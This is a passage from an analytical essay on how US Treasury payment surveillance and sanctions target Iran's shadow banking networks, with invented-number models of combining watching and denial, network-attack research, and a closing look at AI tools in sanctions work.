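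The dollar payment in the third step passes through the United States. The Chinese bank has the role of Bank A in the example of the payment from Brussels to London, the Dubai bank has the role of Bank B, and correspondent banks in the US move the money between them. An American bank can refuse such a payment, but it sees one little-known trading company paying another, and both names may be missing from sanctions lists.

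| Payments that FinCEN flagged in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Other oil companies to Iran-linked oil companies | $1.2 billion |
| Iran-linked oil companies to shipping companies | $473 million |
| Iran-linked oil companies to likely shell companies | $466 million |
| Likely shell companies to other likely shell companies | $3.4 billion |
| Likely shell companies to suspected buyers of technology | $361 million |

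FinCEN seems to have seen mainly the middle of the payment chain. Companies in Hong Kong sent $4.4 billion of the flagged money but received only $1.3 billion, so most of what they sent must have reached them in some other way. Chinese refineries may have paid them in yuan, inside China. At the other end, shell companies in the UAE received about $3.1 billion, while oil and investment companies sent nearly all of the flagged money that left the country. The shell companies may have paid out their dollars locally or changed them into dirhams, the UAE's currency, neither of which requires a bank in New York. Some of the missing payments may also have been too small for FinCEN's analysis, or banks may not have reported them.

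### Where the $9 billion comes from

FinCEN began with suspicious activity reports that banks filed between February 2024 and July 2025, and kept only the transactions from 2024. It added reports from American banks about transfers from foreign institutions it had specified. It then dropped transactions below $500,000 and those whose link to Iran it could not confirm from bank reports or public sources. That left 2,027 transactions, averaging about $4.4 million.

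The $9 billion total may count the same money more than once, so Iran did not necessarily earn that much from these payments. If an oil buyer pays $10 million to an Iran-linked oil company, and the company passes it to a shell company in Hong Kong that sends it to Dubai, the total could rise by $30 million. FinCEN also warns that bank reports may include lawful business and attempted payments. Banks miss some suspicious payments too, so the total could be too high or too low.

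The activity was concentrated. FinCEN linked 166 companies to 95% of it, an average of more than $50 million each. Businesses in Dubai took part in about 70% of the activity by value. If Iran could not replace these companies, OFAC might do great damage by listing a couple of hundred of them.

FinCEN identified likely shell companies partly by general warning signs, such as recent registration, little or no internet presence and large payments without an obvious purpose. It also looked for companies that resembled Iranian firms OFAC had already listed, for example by having a similar name or sharing an address or trading partners. This is sensible because someone who sets up 20 front companies may well use the same office and registration agent for all of them.

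Earlier listings influence who comes under suspicion next. If OFAC listed the wrong company, innocent companies linked to it may look suspicious, while an Iranian network that resembles nothing on the list is easier to miss. Banks also learn the warning signs from FinCEN and report customers who match them, so each round of reports will tend to confirm the pattern FinCEN described from the previous round.

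FinCEN linked 96% of the money to companies in the UAE, Hong Kong or Singapore, and points out that this is consistent with OFAC's recent listings. But the listings don't independently confirm the finding, because similarity to listed companies was one of the tests. Iran probably depends heavily on the three places, which offer easy company registration and good access to banks, but it could do a larger share of its business elsewhere than FinCEN found.

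A second check matters because even accurate warning signs can flag more innocent companies than guilty ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 10,000 small trading companies operate in a city and 100 of them work for Iran. Warning signs that catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest would flag 99 innocent companies, more than half of all those flagged. FinCEN says that it did check for a specific Iranian connection, because the warning signs also fit other kinds of crime. Without a published error rate, outsiders cannot judge how well this worked. FinCEN itself refers cautiously to "likely" shell companies and "potential" Iranian links.

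### Which came first, the report or the listing?

On 6 June 2025 OFAC listed dozens of companies in a network run by Mansour and Nasser Zarringhalam, two Iranians who operated exchange houses. OFAC said that their front companies in the UAE and Hong Kong had helped to handle billions of dollars in illicit oil sales since 2022. The front companies included Magical Eagle Limited in Hong Kong and Golden Pen General Trading in the UAE. On the same day FinCEN (2025) published advice to banks, based partly on its analysis of reports that banks had filed.

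The timing and subject make this grade (b) evidence that bank reports helped OFAC choose its targets. But the Treasury also had human sources. When it announced the listings, it mentioned Iranian whistleblowers who had described officials embezzling billions through the shadow banking network. Someone inside an exchange house could have named its front companies without bank records.

FinCEN's October 2025 analysis gives more examples, from 2024, which involve at least five companies and one oil tanker that OFAC "later designated". In the largest, a Singapore-based subsidiary of a British oil company sent nearly $500 million to an oil company in the UAE that OFAC later listed as an Iranian front. The sender used an account at an American institution, which made the payments highly visible to the US.

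The examples show that the US could have seen the payments before it listed the companies, but not that anyone had recognised them or that banks' reports led to the listings. "Later" means after the payment, and the bank may have reported the payment long after it was made. FinCEN included reports filed up to July 2025, so a bank could have seen a company's name on OFAC's June list, searched its old records and only then reported a payment from 2024.

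### Operation Economic Outcast

The Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August 2026. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Treasury Launches “Operation Economic Outcast” Against Iran* (2026), the department listed nearly 60 people, entities and ships and suspended certain licences. It also named five more sectors of Iran's economy as grounds for sanctions: aviation, digital assets, gold, shipping and technology. *US launches Operation Economic Outcast as Washington targets Iran's enablers* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to remove from the dollar system anyone who laundered money for Iran.

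Four days later FinCEN proposed cutting off the five UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. The branches had about $6 billion in assets and three correspondent relationships with American institutions. FinCEN used section 311, the slower power it had used against Banco Delta Asia and FBME. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) identifies 103 possible Iranian front companies among the bank's customers. They moved about $1.8 billion through the bank between January 2024 and June 2026.

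This case has the best evidence of a link between watching payments and denying access to them. FinCEN wrote that what it already knew about the threat from the bank's customers had "prompted this action", so the evidence is grade (a). It described the data only as non-public information and did not say that it came from suspicious activity reports. The three American correspondents are a likely source, because they would have handled the bank's dollar payments.

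OFAC's earlier listings also made the case against the bank easier to explain. FinCEN named three of the 103 customers, and OFAC had already listed two of them:

- Alpa Trading, which OFAC listed in September 2025, had moved more than $32 million through the bank in 2024 and 2025. FinCEN says it helped to buy products for Iran's defence ministry and the Revolutionary Guard.
- Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading moved more than $29 million between March and July 2025. OFAC listed it in July 2026, a year after the last of those payments.
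- Midas Oil Trading made one payment, of more than $1 million, in January 2025. FinCEN cites press reports that the company launders money for Iran's supreme leader.

These three account for only about 3% of the $1.8 billion. The rest depends on 100 companies that FinCEN did not name, so an outsider can check very little of it. If the bank goes to court, a judge may accept totals from evidence the bank cannot see, as happened to FBME.

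FinCEN chose Banque Misr's branches partly because the suspected Iranian business was large relative to their assets. In the latest 12 months, that business came to $520 million, or almost 9% of those assets. As with Intercam in Mexico, this comparison could count against a bank simply for specialising in foreign payments. FinCEN gave no figures for other banks in the UAE in its finding.

FinCEN also considered keeping the accounts open and requiring American banks to report more about the payments. It rejected that option because front companies would hide the real owners and because it already understood the threat. This is a fair reason to think that more reports on the same payments would add little. But if the three accounts close, FinCEN will probably lose track of some of the bank's customers, who could move to a bank it knows less about.

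The Treasury seems to have chosen a target it could cut off without much disruption. Bessent wanted to give countries time to move away from Iran to avoid upending the global financial system, according to The Korea Times' *US targets Egyptian bank's UAE branches* (2026). The proposal leaves out Banque Misr's business outside the UAE, including in Egypt, and FinCEN expected it to have little effect on international payments. Hong Kong companies had used Chinese accounts for about 81% of their flagged money in 2024, but cutting off a large Chinese bank would be more disruptive. FinCEN's data may be good enough to show which banks matter most to Iran, but the US may be unwilling to act against some of them.

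On 15 October that year, OFAC blocked an Iraqi bank, Iranian offshore banks, oil intermediaries and exchange houses, and FinCEN asked banks to report the misuse of religious charities (Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions Iraqi Bank and Iranian Offshore Lenders*, 2026). On 23 November OFAC listed more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and people. Some of the firms were in the UAE, Turkey and Hong Kong, according to Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (2026).

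FinCEN published its second analysis on the same day as the listings. Hilotin (2026), in *Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury*, treats the two as separate actions. The shared date therefore shows that the Treasury coordinated its announcements, but it is only weak evidence that the reports behind the analysis helped select the targets.

### Almost the same amount each month

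The first analysis covers $9 billion over 12 months and the second covers $14.7 billion over 20 months, so the totals are not directly comparable. The monthly average fell 2%, from $750 million to $735 million. Over 20 months, that difference adds up to $300 million, which is less than one oil company in Singapore sent to a single customer in 2024.

The main route changed more than the total did. In the second period, the three largest routes all ended at banks in the UAE, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026). About $2.6 billion came from banks in mainland China, $981 million from Singapore and $922 million from the United Kingdom.

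FinCEN did not give the same figure for Chinese banks in 2024, but a minimum can be calculated from its other numbers. Companies that were likely shells sent $4.2 billion that year. Of that, Hong Kong companies with Chinese accounts sent $3.7 billion, and shell companies in the UAE received $3 billion. At least $2.5 billion must therefore have gone from those Hong Kong companies to shell companies in the UAE. The UAE companies held a small share of their money in banks outside the country, which could reduce the minimum to about $1.9 billion.

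| | 2024 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged activity, per month | $750 million | $735 million |
| Chinese banks to UAE banks, per month | At least $155 million, more likely over $200 million | $130 million |
| That route's share of the total | At least 21%, more likely 28% or more | 18% |

The route from China to the UAE shrank by at least 16%, and probably by more than a third, while the total hardly changed, so other routes must have grown. The Treasury also said that companies registered in the Marshall Islands and the British Virgin Islands had emerged as a concern. This fits the idea that Iran's networks were moving their business around, although the Treasury described their methods as relatively consistent.

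Suspected front companies moved about $71 million a month through Banque Misr's UAE branches in the first 18 months of FinCEN's data and $43 million a month in the last 12, a fall of about 39% before FinCEN proposed the ban. The bank may have improved its checks or lost customers that OFAC had listed. There was no similar fall in the overall total, so some of the money may have gone to other banks.

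### What the steady total can and cannot show

The comparison does not show whether sanctions worked, because both totals include only activity that banks noticed and reported. FinCEN had been teaching banks to notice more of it through an advisory in June 2025, its first analysis that October, and an alert in May 2026 about front companies and cryptocurrency services used by the Revolutionary Guard (FinCEN, 2026). If banks became better at recognising Iranian payments, the reported total could have stayed level while the real total fell.

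Other errors would work in the opposite direction. For 2024, FinCEN used reports filed up to seven months after the year ended. Its second analysis came out less than three months after the period it covered, so some reports on the last few months may not have been filed yet. Iran could also have moved some trade into yuan, cryptocurrency or netting arrangements like those of Russian importers, which would have reduced the flagged dollars without necessarily reducing its trade.

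FinCEN's method may also have changed. Newsroom America's *Treasury Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) reports that FinCEN called the second analysis an update on the first, which suggests that the two were similar. But a cut-off below $500,000, or reports on a different set of foreign banks, could easily change the total by more than 2%.

An average over 20 months can also hide a late fall. If the networks had moved $900 million a month for 14 months and only $350 million a month for the last six, the total would still have been $14.7 billion. The US and Israel were at war with Iran during those last six months, from March to August 2026. Operation Economic Outcast began only a week before the end of the period, so the total is almost useless for judging the operation.

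The figures are more useful for judging the 2025 listings, especially of the Zarringhalam network. If, for example, OFAC had listed 40 of the 166 companies, and they were of average size and nobody replaced them, the flagged total should have fallen by about a quarter. It fell by 2%, which would be surprising in that case unless new or existing companies had taken over much of the work. But OFAC's targets may have been small or already inactive, and nobody outside the government knows how many of them were among the 166.

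Replacement is the more likely explanation, because a shell company has no factory or staff to lose, and the people who control it are in Iran, where American officials cannot reach them. The Treasury says that Iran's networks operate through thousands of front companies (Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies*, 2026). After a listing, an exchange house can register another company, or use one it already has, and send its customers the new account details. The hard part is probably getting a bank account, since a bank has to be willing to accept a new company that wants to move tens of millions of dollars.

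That would explain why the Treasury also listed a bank and the exchange houses. Each may serve many front companies, so its loss should be harder to repair. The November listings included a "rahbar company", an Iranian bank's affiliate that manages sanctions evasion for the bank's clients. These are better targets if the aim is to slow replacement, but most of the exchange houses are inside Iran, and a listing does not close them. The U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* describes the listing of Kameng Trading, a Hong Kong company that had laundered money for an exchange house already under sanctions. The exchange house may have used Kameng since before its own listing or turned to it as a replacement.

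OFAC listed Naba Alzaki a year after the last of its payments that FinCEN described. If owners expect to use a front company for only a year or two, listings this slow will mostly affect companies whose work is nearly done. Earlier listings would disrupt the owners' business more but leave officials less time to rule out mistakes.

### Iran's costs and the war

A network can become less useful to Iran even if it moves as much money as before, because its agents might charge higher fees, lose money in frozen accounts or steal it. The exchange houses hold large sums abroad for sanctioned banks, which would find it very hard to sue in Dubai if the money disappeared. According to FinCEN, one exchange house, Khandan Exchange, held more than $117 million in foreign currency for such banks.

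The Treasury said in November 2026 that Iran's facilitators had increasingly failed to bring home the country's shrinking export earnings and were stealing from the state. Bessent had said in August that the shadow banking system was "buckling", in a statement quoted by VOA's *U.S. Dismantles Iranian Regime's Global Clandestine Currency Network*. These claims are plausible, and theft would be a cost of using shell companies. But they come from the department that runs the sanctions, and FinCEN's totals cannot be used to check them, because the totals measure transfers between companies, not how much money reached Iran.

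Even reliable figures on Iran's falling oil revenue would not show how much of the fall sanctions caused. JNS's *US sanctions Iranian foreign currency exchange houses, front companies* reports that the Treasury's previous campaign, Economic Fury, ran alongside the American military operation. War can stop exports by damaging terminals or keeping tankers away, even if buyers have a way to pay. It can also raise the price of oil. If the price rose from $60 to $90 a barrel while Iran's exports fell by a third, its revenue and the payments through its shell companies would stay about the same.

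Several kinds of evidence could help separate the effects of sanctions from those of war damage. Sanctions should make Iran accept lower prices than other producers and pay its agents more, and both effects should appear soon after large rounds of listings. War damage should reduce the number of barrels shipped, including to buyers who pay in yuan and never use an American bank. The best period for measuring the effects of sanctions is the 13 or so months between the start of the maximum pressure campaign in February 2025 and the outbreak of war. FinCEN could help by publishing monthly totals for that period, broken down by the age of the companies. If payments by older companies collapsed after each round of listings while payments by companies only a few months old rose to match, there would be little doubt that Iran was replacing the older companies with new ones.

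## Whether watching and denying together are worth more than the sum

Suspected Iranian payments continued at almost the same rate after OFAC's listings, which suggests that knowing whom to cut off is not enough to make denial work. Watching and denying may still be worth more together than apart. Testing that means comparing what a government achieved with both powers to what it could have achieved with only one, or with neither.

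### A test with invented numbers

Let *V* be the value to a government of holding certain powers. Watching and denying are complements if *C* is positive in this formula:

*C* = *V*(both) − *V*(watching only) − *V*(denying only) + *V*(neither)

The formula adds the last term because the other values all include whatever the government would have gained with neither power, and that amount has been subtracted twice when it should be subtracted once. If *C* is zero, each power is worth the same whether or not its holder has the other. If *C* is negative, the powers are substitutes, and having one makes the other less valuable. A large *V*(both) doesn't necessarily mean that *C* is positive. For example, *C* would be zero for a government that gained $500m from each power separately and $1 billion from both together.

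Suppose 1,000 firms use a payment hub and 20 of them evade sanctions, each moving $50m a year for a sanctioned state. The government can cut off 20 firms. It values each dollar it stops at one dollar, and each wrongful cut-off costs $10m. Watching alone is worth $100m, perhaps because it helps prosecutors and negotiators. With neither power, the government gains nothing.

A government that picked 20 firms at random would hit 0.4 evaders on average. It would stop $20m of illicit payments and do $196m of damage to innocent firms, a net loss of $176m. A sensible government would leave the power unused, so *V*(denying only) is zero. Suppose that with watching, 16 of the 20 firms it picks are evaders. The government then stops $800m of illicit payments and does $40m of damage. Adding the $100m from watching brings the total to $860m, so *C* is $760m.

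That figure depends heavily on assuming that a government without payment data knows nothing. OFAC has built cases from newspapers, company registers and informants. If such sources already let the government make 12 of the 20 choices correctly, denial alone is worth $520m and *C* falls to $240m. The $240m comes from four extra correct choices, each stopping a $50m evader and sparing an innocent firm $10m of damage.

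Replacement also reduces *C*. If each evader in the version without other sources can resume business through a new firm after three months, a correct choice stops only $12.5m, and *C* is $160m.

| Version of the example | Denial alone | Both powers | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other sources, no replacement | $0 (unused) | $860m | $760m |
| Other sources make 12 of 20 choices correct | $520m | $860m | $240m |
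| Replacement after three months | $0 (unused) | $260m | $160m |
| Other sources and replacement | $70m | $260m | $90m |

Replacement also raises the share of choices that must be correct for denial to break even, which the table doesn't show. Without replacement, one choice in six must be correct, so a crude list would do. With replacement after three months, 44% must be correct. Fast replacement therefore makes good information more necessary, but it also reduces what the government can gain from it.

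### How much does an attacker need to know?

The example gives every evader the same $50m, but in a real network some firms matter much more than others. Physicists have studied how much it helps to know which ones. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, known as a scale-free network, most nodes had few links and a small number had very many. The researchers removed nodes either at random or starting with the best connected, then measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

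Removing a random 5% of nodes had no effect on the scale-free network, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled its average path length. In the even network, it hardly mattered whether the researchers removed nodes at random or started with the best-connected. A 6,209-node map of the internet gave results similar to those for the scale-free network. Removing its best-connected 2.5%, about 155 nodes, more than tripled the average path length, while removing the same number at random had no effect.

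The gap between the damage from random and ordered removal is roughly what *C* measures, the extra damage that knowledge of the network makes possible. The simulations suggest that watching and denying are strong complements when a few intermediaries hold a network together. When connections are spread evenly, a map of them is nearly useless for choosing targets, although it may still show who is guilty.

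Partial knowledge of a network can give an attacker most of the benefit of full knowledge. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* (2005), Gallos, Cohen and colleagues calculated what share of its nodes a scale-free network must lose before it falls apart. An attacker who removes nodes at random must remove practically all of them. The share falls to about 25% if each removal has a one-in-five chance of hitting one of the best-connected 1%, and to about 7% if the attacker knows all of these hubs. Even quite poor information therefore achieves about four-fifths of the reduction that full knowledge would.

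Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge*, studied an attacker who looks at a few randomly chosen nodes, removes the best connected of them, and repeats. In a network of a million nodes with connections spread fairly evenly, looking at about ten nodes at a time worked almost as well as knowing the whole network. Scale-free networks required slightly larger samples. The result is plausible because the best connected of ten random nodes has a 65% chance of being in the top tenth. An attacker who removed 100,000 nodes this way would also have made a million observations in total, some of them of the same nodes.

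An attacker can manage with even less information. *How to efficiently destroy a network with limited information* (2014) recommends picking a node at random and removing one of its neighbours. Imagine a payment agent with 100 customers who deal with nobody else. Picking one of the 101 at random would find the agent once in 101 tries, but picking a neighbour of that random choice would find the agent 100 times in 101. Investigators do something similar when they start from one suspect's account and ask whom the suspect pays. The study finds that this method beats both random removal and removal guided by a complete map once the cost of collecting information is counted against the benefit.

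Mistakes in an attacker's map of a network also weaken the attack less than one might expect. *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack* (2014) finds that a moderate number of wrong or missing links weakens attacks on scale-free networks only a little. In networks whose links are spread evenly, missing links weaken an attack more than the same number of false ones. But *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* finds that an attack can lose much of its force if it misses one big hub. In its model of the internet, which has 6,470 nodes, the largest hub has 1,458 links.

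These findings are compatible, because random errors will rarely hide the biggest hub. But evaders don't hide things at random. Gallos and colleagues point out that in terrorist or Mafia networks, the people with the most links may also be the least known, so an attacker would remove them less often than if it chose targets at random. The encouraging results on partial knowledge therefore apply best to intermediaries that have no reason to hide, such as a bank with many lawful customers. Cutting off such a bank is also likely to do the most harm to innocent people, and these simulations don't count that harm.

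### Removing the wealth managers

The closest application to sanctions is a study of the professionals who manage money offshore. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (Chang, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) used records leaked to investigative journalists to link rich clients from Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States with their lawyers, accountants and other wealth managers. The Russian network had 6,311 clients and 510 managers. The researchers deleted the three managers with the most clients in each country's network, one at a time. The Russian and Chinese networks collapsed on four measures of size and connectedness after one or two deletions. The American and Hong Kong networks changed comparatively little.

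Chang and colleagues conclude that governments should consider sanctioning the managers instead of, or as well as, their clients. They argue that managers are hard to replace because their work requires rare skills and great trust, whereas anyone can find another firm to register a company. If they are right, a government that knew who the managers were could do lasting damage by sanctioning very few of them.

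The collapse is partly a result of how the researchers built the network. The average client had 1.036 managers, so deleting a manager also deletes nearly all of that manager's clients. In reality, those clients would still have their money and a good reason to look for another manager. The leaks also came from particular firms, so the Russian network may look concentrated partly because of whose files leaked. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their data are fragmentary. They suggest that the bans the US, the EU and the UK introduced in 2022 on selling some professional services to Russians could provide a real test.

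The same records show why a count of connections is a poor guide to targets. Appleby Services (Bermuda) had 72,316 clients in the leaked files, two of them sanctioned Russian oligarchs. Markom Management, a small agency in London, had 369 clients but served six. An official who ranked firms by number of clients would start with Appleby and disrupt the affairs of tens of thousands of people to reach two. To choose well, the official needs to know who the clients are, which a map of connections would not show but detailed surveillance might.

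### When the network rebuilds itself

In all these simulations, a removed node stays removed and the remaining nodes form no new links. But Garantex's operators had a replacement exchange running soon after the police seized the old one. Models in which the target can adapt give much less encouraging results.

van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, built a model of criminal networks from Dutch police intelligence covering 2006 to 2023. Each simulated person decides whether to take part in crime and whom to work with, depending on the costs and benefits. The researchers then simulated arrests, social programmes and the recruitment of informants. Many of the networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting the people who linked others together reduced crime at first, but the effect faded. In some runs crime increased while the links between criminals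 became sparser, which would make the network harder for the police to follow. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes the survivors as smaller, more organised groups.

That result matters for *C* because it means denial can damage surveillance, but it comes from a model. The researchers used police records to work out how densely criminals were connected, but had to assume how common crime was before the arrests. The model offers an explanation of how a crackdown might backfire, but it can't show how often real ones do. Van Elteren and colleagues also cite Operation Venetic, in which European police arrested more than 800 people in 2020. Within months, the Dutch authorities were reporting huge drug seizures in Rotterdam. Large seizures are ambiguous evidence because they may reflect better policing as well as more smuggling.

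Which kind of model is the better guide depends on how quickly the government can act again. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a Brazilian police database, notes that a network needs some time to settle into a new shape after an attack. If the police strike again before then, they can treat the network as if it did not adapt. In the invented example, suppose that evaders need three months to replace a firm and the government needs one more month to find the new one. The government could then run three rounds of cut-offs a year instead of one, each worth $160m, and *C* would rise from $160m to $480m. Finding replacements quickly can therefore be worth more than a slight gain in accuracy.

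The scale of the attack matters too. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated an online drug market using 16,847 real exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked well if the attack was large, but if it affected only a small part of the market, removing many users with few connections or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more trade. Both of these methods require much less knowledge of which users are important. The threat to foreign banks in December 2023 similarly required less knowledge of whom to target.

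Legitimate supply chains also recover. Elliott and Jackson's *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) models a 5% fall in productivity in a $500 billion market for computer chips. The fall costs about $25 billion in the long run, because buyers adjust. In the short run, a 5% shortage of chips stops 5% of the output of everything that contains them, a loss of about $250 billion. The damage from denial may be ten times as large at first as later. Much of that early damage can fall on third parties, as it did with Rusal, and payment records are a poor guide to it.

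A target can also pay another country to keep trading with it. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a sanctioning country and its target competing for a third country's support. An embargo by the sanctioning country alone can reduce the target's welfare by at most about 1.45%. For a range of intermediate goals, the sanctioning country would do better with the third country's help, but the target outbids it. Because the sanctioning country can impose mild sanctions by itself at little cost, the third country has reason to doubt that it would pay much for help. Better payment records would not solve this problem, since the sanctioning country might see its target's trade move to the third country and still be unable to stop it.

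### When targets leave the hub

Denial can reduce what a government learns from watching, even when the denial succeeds at first. A firm that replaces a front company is still visible in New York if it keeps paying in dollars, but may not be if it moves to yuan, cash or netting. Every public cut-off also warns other users that the hub is dangerous, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave.

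In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model how countries protect themselves against a dominant power. Each country can become safer by depending less on the dominant country's banks or suppliers. When many countries do this without coordinating, the world's financial and trading system breaks up more than is good for them. Maggiori calls this a "doom-loop" in slides on the theory. Payment systems are especially prone to it because of network effects.

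Clayton and colleagues also find that a country's power grows disproportionately as it gets close to controlling the whole supply of something. This is because anyone it excludes has to rely on the supply it doesn't control. If a hub handles 99% of payments, that is the remaining 1%. If the hub's share falls to 95%, the remainder is five times as large, so denial is much weaker even though the hub has lost only four percentage points. Its operators would still see 95% of payments, but if evaders were among the first to leave, watching would also have lost much of its value for sanctions.

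This is a theory of the power to deny, and surveillance would have to be added to it. The invented example gives a rough idea of what would change. In the version with other sources and replacement, *C* was $90m. If visible cut-offs drive the evaders off the hub, the government loses the $100m that it could have gained from watching alone. *V*(both) then falls from $260m to $160m and *C* becomes −$10m, which makes the powers weak substitutes. In the version without other sources or replacement, the same loss would reduce *C* only from $760m to $660m. Flight from the hub therefore matters most where denial was not achieving much.

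### Whether to act now or keep watching

American investigators already choose between watching an individual account and closing it. Civic Research Institute's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007) gives the example of a bank that reports a suspicious customer and plans to close the account. An agency asks the bank to keep it open, because the customer would probably move to an offshore institution that nobody can monitor.

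A federal law reproduced by PolicyRisk calls this a "keep open request" and requires a federal agency to notify FinCEN before sending one. The bank may refuse. NCUA (2021), the regulator of American credit unions, says nobody should criticise an institution solely for keeping such an account or for closing it. If the account stays open, the bank must keep monitoring it and filing reports. FinCEN also recommends that a bank tell law enforcement before deciding what to do with an account it knows is under investigation. Otherwise, a cautious bank could accidentally end the investigation by closing the account.

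*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) offers a way to think about when to cut off a target. (This is the political scientist Robert Axelrod, not the export official.) It models an attacker who knows of a secret flaw in an enemy's computers and can exploit it now or save it for later. Using the flaw may reveal it, but the enemy may also find and repair it while the attacker waits. A government can lose its view of a payment network in the same two ways, since evaders may leave after a cut-off or for reasons of their own.

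Let *B* be what the government would gain by cutting off its targets this year, and *F* what its view of the network will be worth next year if it survives. *P* is the chance that the view survives if the government only watches, and *S* the chance if it acts. The discount factor *w* reflects a preference for earlier gains. Acting is worth *B* + *wSF*, and waiting is worth *wPF*. Waiting is therefore better when

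*B* < *w*(*P* − *S*)*F*

Suppose that *w* is 0.9, and that the view has a 90% chance of surviving if the government only watches and a 50% chance if it acts. If cutting off the evaders would gain $760m, as in the version without replacement, the government should wait only if next year's view is worth more than about $2.1 billion. If evaders replace their firms after three months, cutting them off gains only $160m, and the government should wait if the view is worth more than $444m. Fast replacement therefore favors watching, unless it also makes officials' knowledge outdated, as Garantex's frequent wallet changes did.

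Axelrod and Iliev find that it is better to wait if using a resource is likely to expose it, the resource would otherwise last, and very high stakes are rare. If the stakes are the same every year, the owner should use the resource at once. A steady flow of oil money through shell companies seems closer to that case. A government that expects a war might reasonably save some of what it knows, because cutting off an enemy's suppliers in the first month of the war could be worth far more than doing so in peacetime.

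Governments can also raise *S* by hiding the reason for a cut-off. If the Commerce Department warns a bank privately, the customer learns that the account has closed but not necessarily what officials saw. A published finding with dates and amounts reveals much more. But secrecy also gives the customer less chance to correct a mistake, and other banks learn nothing from the case.

Another reason to wait is to be surer of the target. *When is Information Sufficient for Action?* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) models a searcher who receives unreliable tips about where a target is hiding. The searcher can strike at any time, but is penalized for striking the wrong place and also if the target carries out its plan first. With a very large number of hiding places, two wrong tips will almost never name the same one, so once two tips match, the searcher can be almost certain of the location.

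Suppose that 60% of tips are right, that the target takes ten times as long, on average, to complete its plan as a tip takes to arrive, and that hitting the wrong place is a loss of 1. If the target's success is also a loss of 1, the searcher should wait until two tips match, which has an expected loss of 0.27, compared with 0.45 for acting on the first tip. If the target's success is a loss of 5, the searcher should act on the first tip, because the expected loss is 0.82, compared with 1.33 for waiting.

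Sanctions officials face a similar choice when one bank has reported a suspected front company and another might confirm the suspicion in a few months. Waiting makes little sense if the owners are about to abandon the company. Confirmation may also be worth less than in the model, because the model assumes independent tips and banks learn the same warning signs from FinCEN.

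## What an AI with both powers would gain

An AI could help a government find replacement firms sooner. In the invented example of 20 evaders who each need three months to replace a firm, finding each new firm within a month raised the value of combining the two powers from $160m to $480m. If an AI found every new firm at once, the value would rise to about $640m. A faster AI could not raise the value further, because it would have to wait for the evaders to set up their next firms.

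Evaders can use AI too. If it let them replace a firm in a day, each correct cut-off would stop only about $137,000 in payments, while each mistake would still cost $10m. To break even, the government would then have to get almost 99% of its choices right, so choosing targets faster would help little without that accuracy.

An AI's power would also depend on its job. It might advise officials, screen payments under someone else's rules, or control both the transaction data and the blocking of payments.

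| Role | What the AI does | Who decides to block | Closest examples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Searches the data and suggests targets | Officials | FinCEN's algorithms for sorting bank reports |
| Screener | Checks payments and may hold suspicious ones | Banks or hubs, through staff or rules they have set | Swift's anomaly detection |
| Controller | Reads the traffic, chooses whom to block and blocks them | The AI | None publicly known |

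### Algorithms at FinCEN and OFAC

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Reading them all at five minutes each would keep more than 200 people busy for a year. FinCEN produced only about 540 analytical reports for law enforcement and other users. Agencies searched its data more than 63.9 million times. About 61.4 million of those searches came from federal agencies that had connected the data to their own systems, and software probably ran most of them.

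FinCEN screens new filings with automated "business rules", which the U.S. Treasury's *2025 Consolidated Annual Privacy and Civil Liberties Report* describes as a mix of basic queries and advanced algorithms. FinCEN's analysts also use network and text analysis to look for people who fit a suspicious pattern, so they can use software to find people no investigator has named. The agreement on SWIFT records forbids this kind of search because it requires every query to begin with a suspect.

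In 2025 FinCEN used bank reports in investigations under section 311 and the fentanyl law. Staff review what the rules flag, and FinCEN says it takes no adverse action against individuals based solely on bank reports. FinCEN tests the rules before and during use, but the Treasury's account gives no error rates.

OFAC seems to use less AI. In the U.S. Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026), OFAC answered "none of the above" to a list of questions about whether its main computer systems used AI, even in part. The answer covers only those systems, and the case system holds unclassified work, so OFAC could have AI tools elsewhere.

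Malik (2025), the Treasury's chief AI officer, writes in *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* that AI models help the department detect sanctions evasion, but does not name a tool or an office. A governance board directly oversees high-impact uses of AI. Malik also describes a pilot chat tool for staff, including lawyers and policy officials. An official might use such a tool to summarise the evidence on a target even if the case system contains no AI.

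In all of these uses, the AI advises and people make the final decision. But its advice can have a great deal of influence if nobody has time to check it. If an AI proposed 500 targets in a day, an official with eight hours to review them would have less than a minute for each. A very high approval rate might then mean that the AI was accurate or that the official was approving targets without checking them. The overseers of SWIFT searches, who refused 0.38% of them, raised the same doubt.

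### What banks and payment hubs use

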